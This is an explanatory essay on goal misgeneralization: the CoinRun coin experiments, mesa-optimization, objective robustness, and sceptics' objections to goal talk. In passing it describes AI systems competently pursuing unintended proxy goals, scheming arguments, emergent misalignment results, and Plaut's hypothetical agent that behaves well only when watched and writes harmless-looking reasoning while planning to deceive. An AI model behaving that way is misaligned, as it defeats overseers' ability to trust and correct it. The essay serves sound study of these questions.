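# Does goal misgeneralization add anything to ordinary out-of-distribution error?

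## One failure and two ways to describe it

In goal misgeneralization, a machine learning system learns from correct feedback and does well in training, but then meets conditions its designers did not train it for. It remains competent there, but uses that competence to do something they did not intend. The term dates from around 2022 and comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers want. Some alignment researchers think a powerful AI system could become dangerous in this way. Sceptics think the term adds very little. They point out that learned systems have always made mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, and they consider "it pursued the wrong goal" just a description of an ordinary mistake in human terms.

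### The coin experiment

The standard example is a simple video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well game-playing programs handle levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and a coin sits at the far right, with obstacles in between, some moving, that kill the character on contact. Software generates the levels, so researchers can train a program on one batch and test it on another.

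The program that plays the game is called the agent. Its policy is the rule that chooses a move based on what is on the screen, and here it is a neural network that takes in pixels. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning. As it plays, it receives a number called the reward, which in CoinRun comes only from the coin, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to more reward become more likely.

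Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels. The coin was worth 10 and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested the agent on levels where the coin lay at a random spot the character could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it usually ignored the coin on the way. The same happened when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

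The agent picked up some of the moved coins, but probably because it bumped into them while heading right, not because it was looking for them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reran the experiment with a different learning algorithm and then made the coin invisible. An agent that had trained only with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

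### Described as an error

The level generator produces some kinds of level often, some rarely and some never. Researchers call this pattern of probabilities a distribution. Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same distribution, so the test levels were new but of a familiar kind. Langosco and colleagues changed the distribution so that a coin in the middle of the level, which could not appear in training, appeared often in the test. Such a difference between training conditions and the conditions of use is a distribution shift, and poor performance that results from one is an out-of-distribution error.

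The CoinRun result can be described in these terms without mentioning what the agent wants. Training settles what the network does on screens like the training screens. On every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same place and earn the same reward, so the training data cannot favour one over the other. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn. It learned something like "go right". When researchers moved the coin, a function that had fitted the training levels well gave bad answers, much as a curve fitted to ten years of sales figures can give a badly wrong forecast for year fifty.

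Some later evidence favours this description. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and let it call on a second agent trained with moved coins. They then trained two small controllers to decide when to call for help. The controller that received the raw screen called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other controller received only the first agent's internal representation of the screen. It called for help *less* often when the coin was present (6.1% of the time, against 13.4% when it was absent), and ledges seemed to prompt its calls. Trinh and colleagues infer that the first agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

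If they are right, it is misleading to picture an agent that notices the coin and chooses not to take it. But the inference is indirect, since a controller can fail to use information that is there. The finding doesn't rule out a goal either, because an agent whose goal is to reach the right-hand end doesn't need to represent coins.

### Described as a misplaced goal

The other description is that the agent is trying to reach the end of the level. Its designers' intended goal was getting the coin, and they rewarded that goal correctly. The end of the level is a proxy, meaning something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not later. The agent learned to pursue the proxy, and nobody could have told from its training score which of the two it was pursuing.

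This description is attractive because the failure is so orderly. An agent that meets a coin in an unfamiliar place could fail in many ways, such as stopping, jumping on the spot or walking into an enemy. This one goes to the same kind of place on level after level, even though the levels differ and it has to make different moves each time to get there. Describing the agent as heading for the end of the level lets us predict where it will go, which we couldn't do if we knew only that it had made an out-of-distribution error and would get a low reward.

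A sceptic can explain most of this without a goal. The rule "move right and dodge whatever is in the way" mentions no aim and predicts the same behaviour on the moved-coin levels. It is also unclear which goal the agent would have, since moving right, reaching the end and reaching the wall all coincide on an ordinary level (Langosco and colleagues separated some of these with an end wall that the agent could walk through). The moved coin shows that the agent did not learn to seek coins, but it isn't enough by itself to show that "goal" is the right word for what the agent did learn.

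### What the definitions require

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning as a failure in which an agent earns low reward in an environment that differs from training, because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the reward it trained on the intended objective and the one it appears to optimize the behavioural objective. The definition concerns what the agent does and leaves its inner workings open. Their formal version compares how well goal-directed and goal-free models account for the agent's path.

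Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary for this failure but not sufficient, even together. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail under any change. Second, there must be a proxy that tracks the intended objective in training and stops tracking it afterwards.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, including ones that never receive a reward. Theirs has three parts, all of which concern the new conditions:

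- The system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Behaviour is "consistent with" a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. The idea draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had aims. Shah and colleagues explicitly do not require the system to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. Much of the complaint about "human terms" therefore doesn't apply to their definition, though it may apply to looser talk.

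The first part, about capability for the intended goal, has no counterpart in the definition from Langosco and colleagues. It rules out cases where the system couldn't have done the intended task in the new conditions, since lack of ability explains those failures without a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. They call this criterion provisional.

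CoinRun probably passes the tuning test, though less clearly than one might expect. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" when it lies somewhere new, and Trinh and colleagues found no sign that their agent represented the coin at all. But the agent can already run, jump and dodge, which seem to be most of the skills it needs to fetch the coin, so a little extra training might well supply the rest. This is a guess, because when the two groups varied the coin's position in training, they trained agents that way from the start instead of briefly retraining the agent that had failed. Shah and colleagues still count CoinRun as goal misgeneralization.

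Both definitions assume that the feedback in training was correct. If the designers had rewarded the agent for distance travelled, and it had then ignored coins, the fault would lie in the reward. Researchers call that specification gaming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a looser definition. It describes goal misgeneralization as learning an unintended goal that fits the training data "but produces undesired outputs in new situations", and doesn't mention competence. Perhaps talk of a learned goal implies competence, but many more reported failures qualify under this wording.

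### When the competence goes as well

A system that misgeneralizes its goal remains competent, unlike one with a capability failure, which stops doing anything sensible. The clearest example of the difference is a single agent that failed in both ways.

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe an agent in a simulated 3D world whose task is to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next. In training, the agent often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow that partner. In one test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another, they left the view unchanged but gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner past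 all the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward. Its inputs included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. The researchers write that the agent "competently pursues the goal" of following its partner.

"The model erred outside its training distribution" is true of both tests, but it leaves out the most obvious difference between them. CoinRun allows a similar comparison. In slides on their paper, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

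Someone determined to find a goal could still say that the stuck agent was flawlessly pursuing the goal of staying near the top of the map. Any behaviour is a perfect performance of some task if the task can be defined as doing exactly that. Shah and colleagues deal with this by requiring a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible. Following a moving partner through an obstacle course qualifies, and sitting still does not. That seems right to me, and too clear to argue over, but whether a task is "non-trivial" is a judgement, and the harder cases will depend on it.

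Real failures can also be mixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the two kinds are often hard to tell apart, and that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may itself lead to a loss of capability. Researchers who control the environment can at least check. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports two such checks on agents that had earned low reward. One measures performance on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same behaviour, because an agent that has simply become incompetent should do badly there too. The other scores the agent by the proxy on levels where the goals conflict. In a game where agents collect keys to open chests, no conflicting level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake. An agent that does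 well on both checks still has its skills, so a loss of capability does not explain its low reward.

### What is in dispute

Nobody in this debate denies that goal misgeneralization is out-of-distribution error. Shah and colleagues call it "a strict subset of generalization failures", and Langosco and colleagues introduce it as a type of out-of-distribution failure in their first sentence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as a case of misgeneralization. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) note that unpredictable behaviour outside the training distribution occurs throughout machine learning, then single out the agents that stay coherent and goal-directed when it happens.

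Defenders of the term already accept that the CoinRun agent extrapolated badly, so a sceptic who shows this hasn't refuted them. But defining goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures doesn't show that the term is useful. Generalization failures that happen on a Tuesday are also a strict subset, and they don't need a name, because knowing the day tells you nothing else about the failure.

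Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category with its own causes and problems, and they compare it to adversarial failures, where someone makes small deliberate changes to an input to fool a model. Adversarial failures are also errors on unusual inputs, but the category is useful because an engineer who knows a failure is adversarial can expect an opponent to look for the next weak spot. "Goal misgeneralization" is similarly useful only if an engineer can learn more from it than from "out-of-distribution error" about where a failure came from, what the system will do next, or how to fix it.

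## How the problem was separated from distributional shift

"Goal misgeneralization" is the latest of several names for a problem that researchers began to separate from distribution shift in 2019. Some earlier names imply only that a system stayed competent at the wrong thing, while others imply that it stores a goal internally and searches for ways to reach it. People who use "goal misgeneralization" today don't always say which they mean.

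### One robustness problem among several

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Two of the five arise because the designers wrote down the wrong objective function, the formula that scores what the system does. Another, distributional shift, remains a problem even when the objective is right. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning materials work well, and it does damage when it uses them in an office. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before.

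"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model that trains on one distribution, p₀, and is then used on another, p\*. The model should often perform well on p\* and know when it is performing badly. Performance is measured on a single scale, so a robot that freezes in the office scores as badly as one that works efficiently but ruins the carpet.

One method they discuss assumes that the right answer for a given input x never changes and only the frequency of inputs does. An engineer can then weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that are more common in deployment than in training count for more. They warn that this weighting becomes unreliable when the training and deployment distributions are far apart. The method would not help in CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran past coins that researchers had moved, because no training level had a coin in the middle and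 reweighting the levels could not add one.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues also attributed these failures to the system's beliefs, saying that it would behave correctly if those beliefs were perfect. An agent might overload a power grid, for example, because it wrongly and confidently perceives a shortage in some region, and correcting its perception would prevent the harm. But telling an agent where the coin is won't help if it has learned to head for the wall. A sceptic could fit the coin case into the 2016 account by stretching "beliefs" to include beliefs about what earns reward, but later writers thought the case deserved separate treatment.

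### Systems that search for themselves

Training searches for network settings that score well on the designers' objective, called the base objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen if this search found a network that also runs a search, looking through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, so it may differ from the base objective. They named the problem of closing that gap inner alignment.

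Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on the algorithm it runs and can't be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore used a separate term, behavioural objective, for what a system appears to optimize.

Their example of a mismatch is an agent trained to find doors in mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but every door in training is red, so a reward for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. The agent then faces mazes with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the blue doors. If it reliably goes to the red objects instead, they call it pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but not in general. They describe this as a robustness problem in which the system's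 capabilities might generalize while its objective does not.

This gave the failure a possible mechanism. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so its behaviour should keep serving that objective after a shift, even when that requires actions it never took in training. There is much less reason to expect this of a system that has only learned a bundle of habits.

Hubinger and colleagues also used a toy model to argue that varied environments favour such systems. Suppose there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training has a fixed amount of optimization power, P. It can spend some of this, f(x), on building a network that does an amount x of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets, and it has to spread the rest over all N situations. Each situation then gets

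(P − f(x)) / N + x

units of optimization. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the network's own search counts for more. They say themselves that the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions.

All of this was argued without experiments. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimizer because networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Moving the coin in CoinRun cannot establish that the agent is a misaligned mesa-optimizer, because that is a claim about the agent's internals.

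### Two axes instead of one

Mikulik's short note *2-D Robustness* (2019) is entirely about the split between capabilities and objective, a framing he had developed with three co-authors while working on learned optimization. He wrote about mesa-optimizers, but the split doesn't require a model to search internally.

Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, the drop in performance on the designers' objective when conditions change. Mikulik proposed two axes, "capabilities" and "alignment", which separate two kinds of failure that look alike on a single scale. After a shift, a system can score badly because it breaks, or because it competently achieves something other than the base objective.

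Putting capabilities and objectives on separate axes shows that more robust capabilities help only as far as the objective is also robust. A single scale can't show this, because more robustness on it is always better. Mikulik suggested that for some systems, people might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

He also admitted that he saw no obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas anyone can measure the single scale by comparing scores before and after a shift. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed measuring capabilities by inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new conditions, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well by that reward.

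The proposal depends on inferring the right reward, which is hard. If the method assumes that the system acts optimally, it will interpret a clumsy system as an expert pursuing some peculiar goal, and every capability failure will be classified as an objective failure. Another commenter raised this difficulty but thought that people could still tell the two kinds of failure apart in practice. For example, a robot that plans by searching may do badly in a new setting because the reward is too hard for its search algorithm to optimize. Since its designers specified that reward by hand, people are unlikely to conclude that the robot had a different objective. The commenter added that researchers can also run experiments, such as fine-tuning the system (giving it a little extra training) to see what changes.

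### Objective robustness

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defined the two axes. A system is capability robust if it performs well on its own behavioural objective outside the training distribution. It is objective robust if pursuing that objective perfectly would not conflict with the base objective.

By then people were using "inner alignment" both for the gap between base objective and mesa-objective and for any case where capabilities generalize and the objective doesn't. Hubinger kept "inner alignment" for systems that run an internal search and used "objective robustness" for the broader idea. A system without internal search can fail to be objective robust, so people can now report such a failure without claiming anything about search.

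Hubinger's definitions had the same measurement problem. He defined the behavioural objective as the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from a system's behaviour. If that method treats all behaviour as optimal, every system counts as capability robust, because the inferred objective fits everything the system does, including its mistakes. A commenter objected that the meaning of "perfect" here is far from clear.

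Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, had a different doubt. In a draft entry that he posted as a comment, he expected performance to rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness. He preferred to separate them less sharply than Hubinger did. Shah later proposed the name "goal misgeneralization", which is consistent with his doubt because a category can be useful without a sharp boundary.

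Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported the first experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper with the CoinRun result. They treated learned optimizers as a noteworthy special case and did not assume that an agent represents its objective explicitly. Instead of requiring perfect inference, they said that a system has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does. This excludes the goal of doing exactly what the system does, because attributing that goal to the system doesn't help predict anything.

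One experiment by Koch and colleagues resembles the 2019 red-door example. An agent learned to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. In training, the goal could have been either the colour or the shape. They call the agent's choice undesirable only if its designers wanted it to collect gems. The same behaviour would be a success if the designers had wanted yellow things, so the label depends on their intention as well as on the agent.

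### The change of name in 2022

By the 2022 paper, its authors had replaced the name "objective robustness" with "goal misgeneralization", a term for which they thank Shah. Readers could easily have taken the old name to mean reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing, because "objective" in machine learning often means the formula the designers wrote down, as it did in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

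Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the system scores on its reward function. A system with a misspecified reward scores highly while behaving in a way nobody intended, whereas one that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly because it is pursuing something else.

They also avoided calling the failure "misaligned mesa-optimization", because they wanted to stress its connection with out-of-distribution generalization and didn't want the concept to depend on whether anything inside the agent optimizes. Someone who follows their usage is therefore making a claim about behaviour under a shift, and finding no search inside the agent would not refute it.

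Shah and colleagues, whose own paper followed later that year, kept the same connection and call goal misgeneralization "a specific form of robustness failure".

### The "natural category" claim

Koch and colleagues claimed in 2021 that objective robustness failures form a natural category, and compared them to adversarial failures. Langosco and colleagues kept both the claim and the comparison when they renamed the problem goal misgeneralization.

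Koch and colleagues argue that the problems are distinct because an incompetent system can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to pursue the wrong objective. The case for distinct causes is more mixed. In its favour, they list conditions that make an agent more likely to learn a proxy. For instance, the proxy may be simpler than the true reward or give feedback more often. The causes also differ in that goal misgeneralization requires varied training, without which agents tend to fail by repeating memorised moves.

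But the same preprint also gives a different account. Koch and colleagues write that models tend to misgeneralize because they learn spurious correlations, and that such a model may then fail either incapably or capably, with notably different consequences. On that account, the two failures share a cause. Anyone who relies on the "natural category" claim should say whether it is about causes or consequences, because the preprint better supports the claim about consequences.

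The comparison with adversarial failures is also fairly loose. Koch and colleagues place both problems under the general aim of doing well in the worst case over a set of possible test environments. For adversarial images, that set often contains every image that differs from a given one by a tiny amount. For goal misgeneralization, the environments that matter are those where the proxy and the reward diverge. But a failure is adversarial because of where the input came from, which an engineer can often establish without interpreting the system's behaviour. To call a failure goal misgeneralization, the engineer has to judge that the behaviour was competent and say what it was competent at.

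A single failure can also belong to both categories. Koch and colleagues mentioned that an adversary might deliberately cause a shift that separates an agent's behavioural objective from its training objective. They also wrote that a better classification might replace their split between objective and capability robustness, although they thought it clear that different kinds of robustness failure exist.

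### The term in international reports

The term has since reached policymakers through the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI that grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders. Its glossary describes goal misgeneralization as a system correctly following an objective in training but applying it "in unintended ways" in a different environment. Taken literally, this means the system keeps the right objective and misapplies it, whereas in the 2022 definition the agent appears to optimize a *different* reward.

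*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is closer to the 2022 usage, since it describes an AI that learns a goal that appears correct in training but turns out to be wrong in use. It also relates the problem to inner misalignment, the 2019 idea that Langosco and colleagues had kept out of their definition. It attributes goal misgeneralization to training on a limited amount of data, which is only partly right for CoinRun, where the data lacked variety. More levels with the coin at the far end would not have separated the coin from the wall.

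In the 2026 edition of the international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term goal misgeneralization for a model that draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". By itself, this definition covers almost any generalization error, such as when an image classifier that has seen cows only in Alpine pastures fails to recognise one on a beach. The surrounding text narrows the definition, which appears in a box on how misalignment can arise, within a section on loss of control. The box describes a misaligned model as one that has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The definition doesn't mention competence, so readers have to infer that part from the accompanying example.

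That example is CoinRun, the only experiment on goal misgeneralisation that Bengio and colleagues describe in the box. Their subject is general-purpose AI, and a small agent trained on one video game can show that the failure is possible but not how often general-purpose systems fail this way.

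## The objection that the term only relabels a known error

Sceptics accept the CoinRun results, in which the agent ran well but went past the coins, but they object to the word "goal". Some think the word leads researchers to assume things they ought to show. Others think a trained network has no goals beyond the pattern in its behaviour, or that engineers can study that pattern without referring to goals. Some people who worry a great deal about what AI systems will pursue have the opposite complaint, that "misgeneralization" makes the problem sound like an honest mistake.

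### Names that assume what needs showing

"Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", which the computer scientist Drew McDermott published in a newsletter for AI researchers in April 1976, attacked the habits of his own field. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, it concentrates on three mistakes. One is what McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", where a mnemonic is the name a programmer gives to a piece of a program, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. He proposed that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see if he can convince anyone that G0034 does some part of understanding. The passage still circulates, for instance on the web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which takes it from an essay by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

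McDermott accepted naming code after its purpose when the programmer already knows how to achieve that purpose. In AI nobody knew how, so naming a program this way credited it with work that remained to be done. He thought funding for "mechanical translation" might have been affected if the funders had known it as "word-by-word text manipulation".

In 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied the warning to his own field. His list of suspect terms includes "reward", "agent", "inner goal" and "objective". "Reward" suggests something the system finds attractive, though it is only a training signal. "Objective" can mean the formula that scores a network in training, or something inside the network that controls its choices. A writer who treats the two meanings as the same assumes, without evidence, that training copies its own scoring rule into the system. Turner conceded that researchers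 need some of these terms to communicate, but he still thought the terms distort people's thinking, and that a lot of the case for AI accidents comes down to "a set of subtle word games".

"Goal misgeneralization" isn't on Turner's list, but it could be. People readily see goals in behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which simple patterns of motion gave observers an impression of goal-directedness, and a cartoon figure that runs and jumps to a wall is much more suggestive. The name can also lead writers to overstate results. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents studies of goal misgeneralization as the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". But the definitions in those studies concern behaviour, and an agent can meet them even if nothing like a goal has emerged inside it.

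Most of the people who replied to Turner agreed that the vocabulary is suggestive. One pointed out that evidence of this is hardly evidence that the case for danger depends on the vocabulary. Another proposed criticizing arguments instead of language. If a loaded word leads someone to a wrong conclusion, a critic can spell out what the word means and show where the reasoning fails. Until then, the critic should assume that the speaker isn't confused. A third advised keeping a typical example in mind and checking every step of an argument against it.

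A misgeneralized goal doesn't by itself imply that a system will resist attempts to correct it. The CoinRun agent has a misgeneralized goal by the published definitions, but it can't resist correction because it has no way of affecting its own training. An argument that more capable systems would resist needs a further premise, which may be true, about what those systems would know and do.

Renaming the failure G0034 applies McDermott's own test. A system shows G0034 when, in new conditions, it doesn't do the intended task, though a little tuning would enable it to, and it scores close to the best possible on some other non-trivial task. This is roughly Shah and colleagues' definition without the word "goal". It still separates the agent that followed its misleading partner around an obstacle course from the same agent stuck at the top of the map with its view upside down. The category therefore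 doesn't depend on the name, but renaming it removes the expectation that the system will persist, make plans or defend itself. Claims that it will do those things need separate evidence.

In *Position*, a recent version of McDermott's complaint, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) try to say how much evidence researchers need to describe AI failures in human terms such as deception and self-preservation. They examine research that uses such terms and distinguish claims that a model behaves in a certain way, claims that the behaviour has some harmful effect, and claims that a particular cause or internal mechanism explains it. Researchers often have evidence only of the behaviour but write as if they also had evidence of its cause or mechanism. A model that appears to protect a goal may have followed an ambiguous instruction, played a role, or learned a crude habit such as "finish the task".

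Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment on emergent misalignment that gives sceptics of goal talk some support. In emergent misalignment, a language model given extra training on narrow, bad data starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers instead gave a model extra training on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar material, 4.52% did. Some of what looks like a change of character may therefore be an effect of any unusual training. The measurement is unsteady, since in other comparisons the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on which model scored the answers and where the researchers set the cutoff for misalignment.

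By these standards, the CoinRun work does better than much of the research that Gupta and colleagues criticize, because the experimenters intervened by varying the coin's position in training. The failure then went away, which is good evidence that its cause lay in the training data but isn't evidence that the network represents a goal internally. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to define words like "goal" for each study, not abandon them. They also grant that goal-directedness may arise from optimization in both animals and machines. If so, calling it a human trait also assumes a conclusion.

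### Goals as summaries of behaviour

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks the idea behind the term while arguing against the prediction that future AI systems will scheme, that is, pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for that prediction is that a great many goals would lead a system to scheme and so do well in training, while only a few specific goals would lead it to do well without scheming, so training will probably produce a schemer. The same reasoning would make goal misgeneralization look almost inevitable, because countless goals fit any set of training data and only one is the intended goal.

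They answer by applying the same argument to a case where its conclusion is false. A neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and almost all the functions that get those 992 right get most of the others wrong. Counting these functions would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on other sums. Training has strong biases, so the number of bad solutions that fit the data is a poor guide to which solution training will find.

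Joe Carlsmith replied to criticism of his report on scheming that counting possibilities is still reasonable when we know nothing else. If Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian, we should assign a high probability to "Chinese". Suppose we also learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about dinner very much. But his defence is weaker for goal misgeneralization than for scheming, because researchers can train an agent in a small experiment and see how it behaves. Shah and colleagues don't rely on counting. They say their account shows only that training *could* produce either goal, not which one it will produce.

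Goal realism, as Belrose and Pope call it, is the view that a system's goal is something real inside it that explains its behaviour. A crude version imagines a "goal slot" next to a general engine for achieving goals, so that changing what is in the slot would redirect the whole system. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, on which a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may then find it convenient to sum up those habits as a goal. They think training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because an engine that can serve any goal has to carry a lot of information that is useless for its actual goal.

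Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit inner objective may not pursue it in the ordinary sense. In their example, hospital software asks a language model for N plans for an operation, has a classifier estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a large enough N, they expect the software to pick plans that merely fool the classifier, like telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than ruthless ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is a fair warning against predicting a system's behavior from an objective found inside its network, as talk of mesa-optimizers encourages people to do. The example is less clear than they suggest, though, because never operating is a fairly effective way for a hospital to avoid being sued over its operations.

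Belrose and Pope's last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at dots eat equally well, so natural selection can't favor one over the other. Fodor took this as a reason to attack the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has one exact inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of AI training and the systems it produces.

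The coin and the wall closely resemble the fly and the dot, but the CoinRun experimenters separated the coin from the wall, and the agent went to the wall. We can describe that result without deciding what goal, if any, the network had, just as someone could roll black pellets past a frog and watch what it does. A distribution shift changes "the situations they are likely to meet". One commenter on the essay was surprised that it presented evolution as a success in this respect, given that fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea.

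Matthew Barnett, who agrees that the counting argument is weak, replied that one can expect AI systems to have goals without accepting goal realism. People will build systems that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and some of those goals will be ones the designers didn't intend. Belrose answered that she and Pope had never meant to deny that some AI systems are well described as having goals. They had brought up goal realism to block one way of rescuing the counting argument. Given that clarification, very little in the essay conflicts with the published definitions of goal misgeneralization, which involve no claim about inner goals.

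Shah and colleagues treat goals as somewhat loose summaries of behaviour. In one of their experiments, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters that chase it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed when it could have been collecting apples. Its behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal, preferring shields only while there were monsters, and the most extreme alternative, always preferring shields. The result is clear without deciding which goal the agent really had.

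This looseness has a drawback. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on which goals the observer thought to consider. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good at obtaining it, and random wandering looks the same as searching. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a chosen model fits a system.

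That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds because some models of an agent's behavior fit much better than others. On CoinRun levels with moved coins, "it is heading for the right-hand end" fits the agent well, while "it is after the coin" fits badly. Someone who reports a misgeneralized goal should say which alternatives they compared it with. If they compared it with none, Rajcic and Søgaard's objection applies in full.

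### Whether behaviour is enough

If goals are only summaries, perhaps engineers could skip them. Plaut (2026) comes close to recommending this in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He reasons that developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the cause is probably some difference between training and use. He groups rogue AI with much more ordinary failures, such as a network that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He allows exceptions, including faults already present in training and harm caused by interactions between individually safe systems.

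Plaut considers an agent whose designers want it to make as many paperclips as possible within the law, but which has learned only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it never gets a chance to break the law, it will behave as they hoped. It might also behave well whenever someone is watching. We can call it misaligned in those conditions only by appealing to its "true internal goal", which Plaut points out nobody can observe directly and which "may not even be a coherent concept". The agent's written reasoning wouldn't prove what its goal is, because an agent planning to deceive could write something harmless. Plaut thinks a bad goal matters only because it predicts bad behaviour later. He would therefore ask whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and he counts a change from being supervised to being unsupervised as one more distribution shift.

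There is a mathematical relative of this proposal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest that designers write down many specific requirements instead of one overall objective. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ that scores mistakes, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for how much loss is acceptable. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary roads and another rare hazards, so that smooth driving on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting things. If T is a distribution over requirements, a good system h is one that makes this probability small:

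P[ average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ ], with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

The developer trains the system on some requirements and tests it on new ones. If the system satisfies the training requirements but violates the new ones, its success in training was misleading. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate how many new requirements such a test needs. With losses and thresholds scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their simplest method squares each violation and compares the average on new requirements with the average on the training ones. Estimating that difference to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes 3,506 new requirements and ten situations for each.

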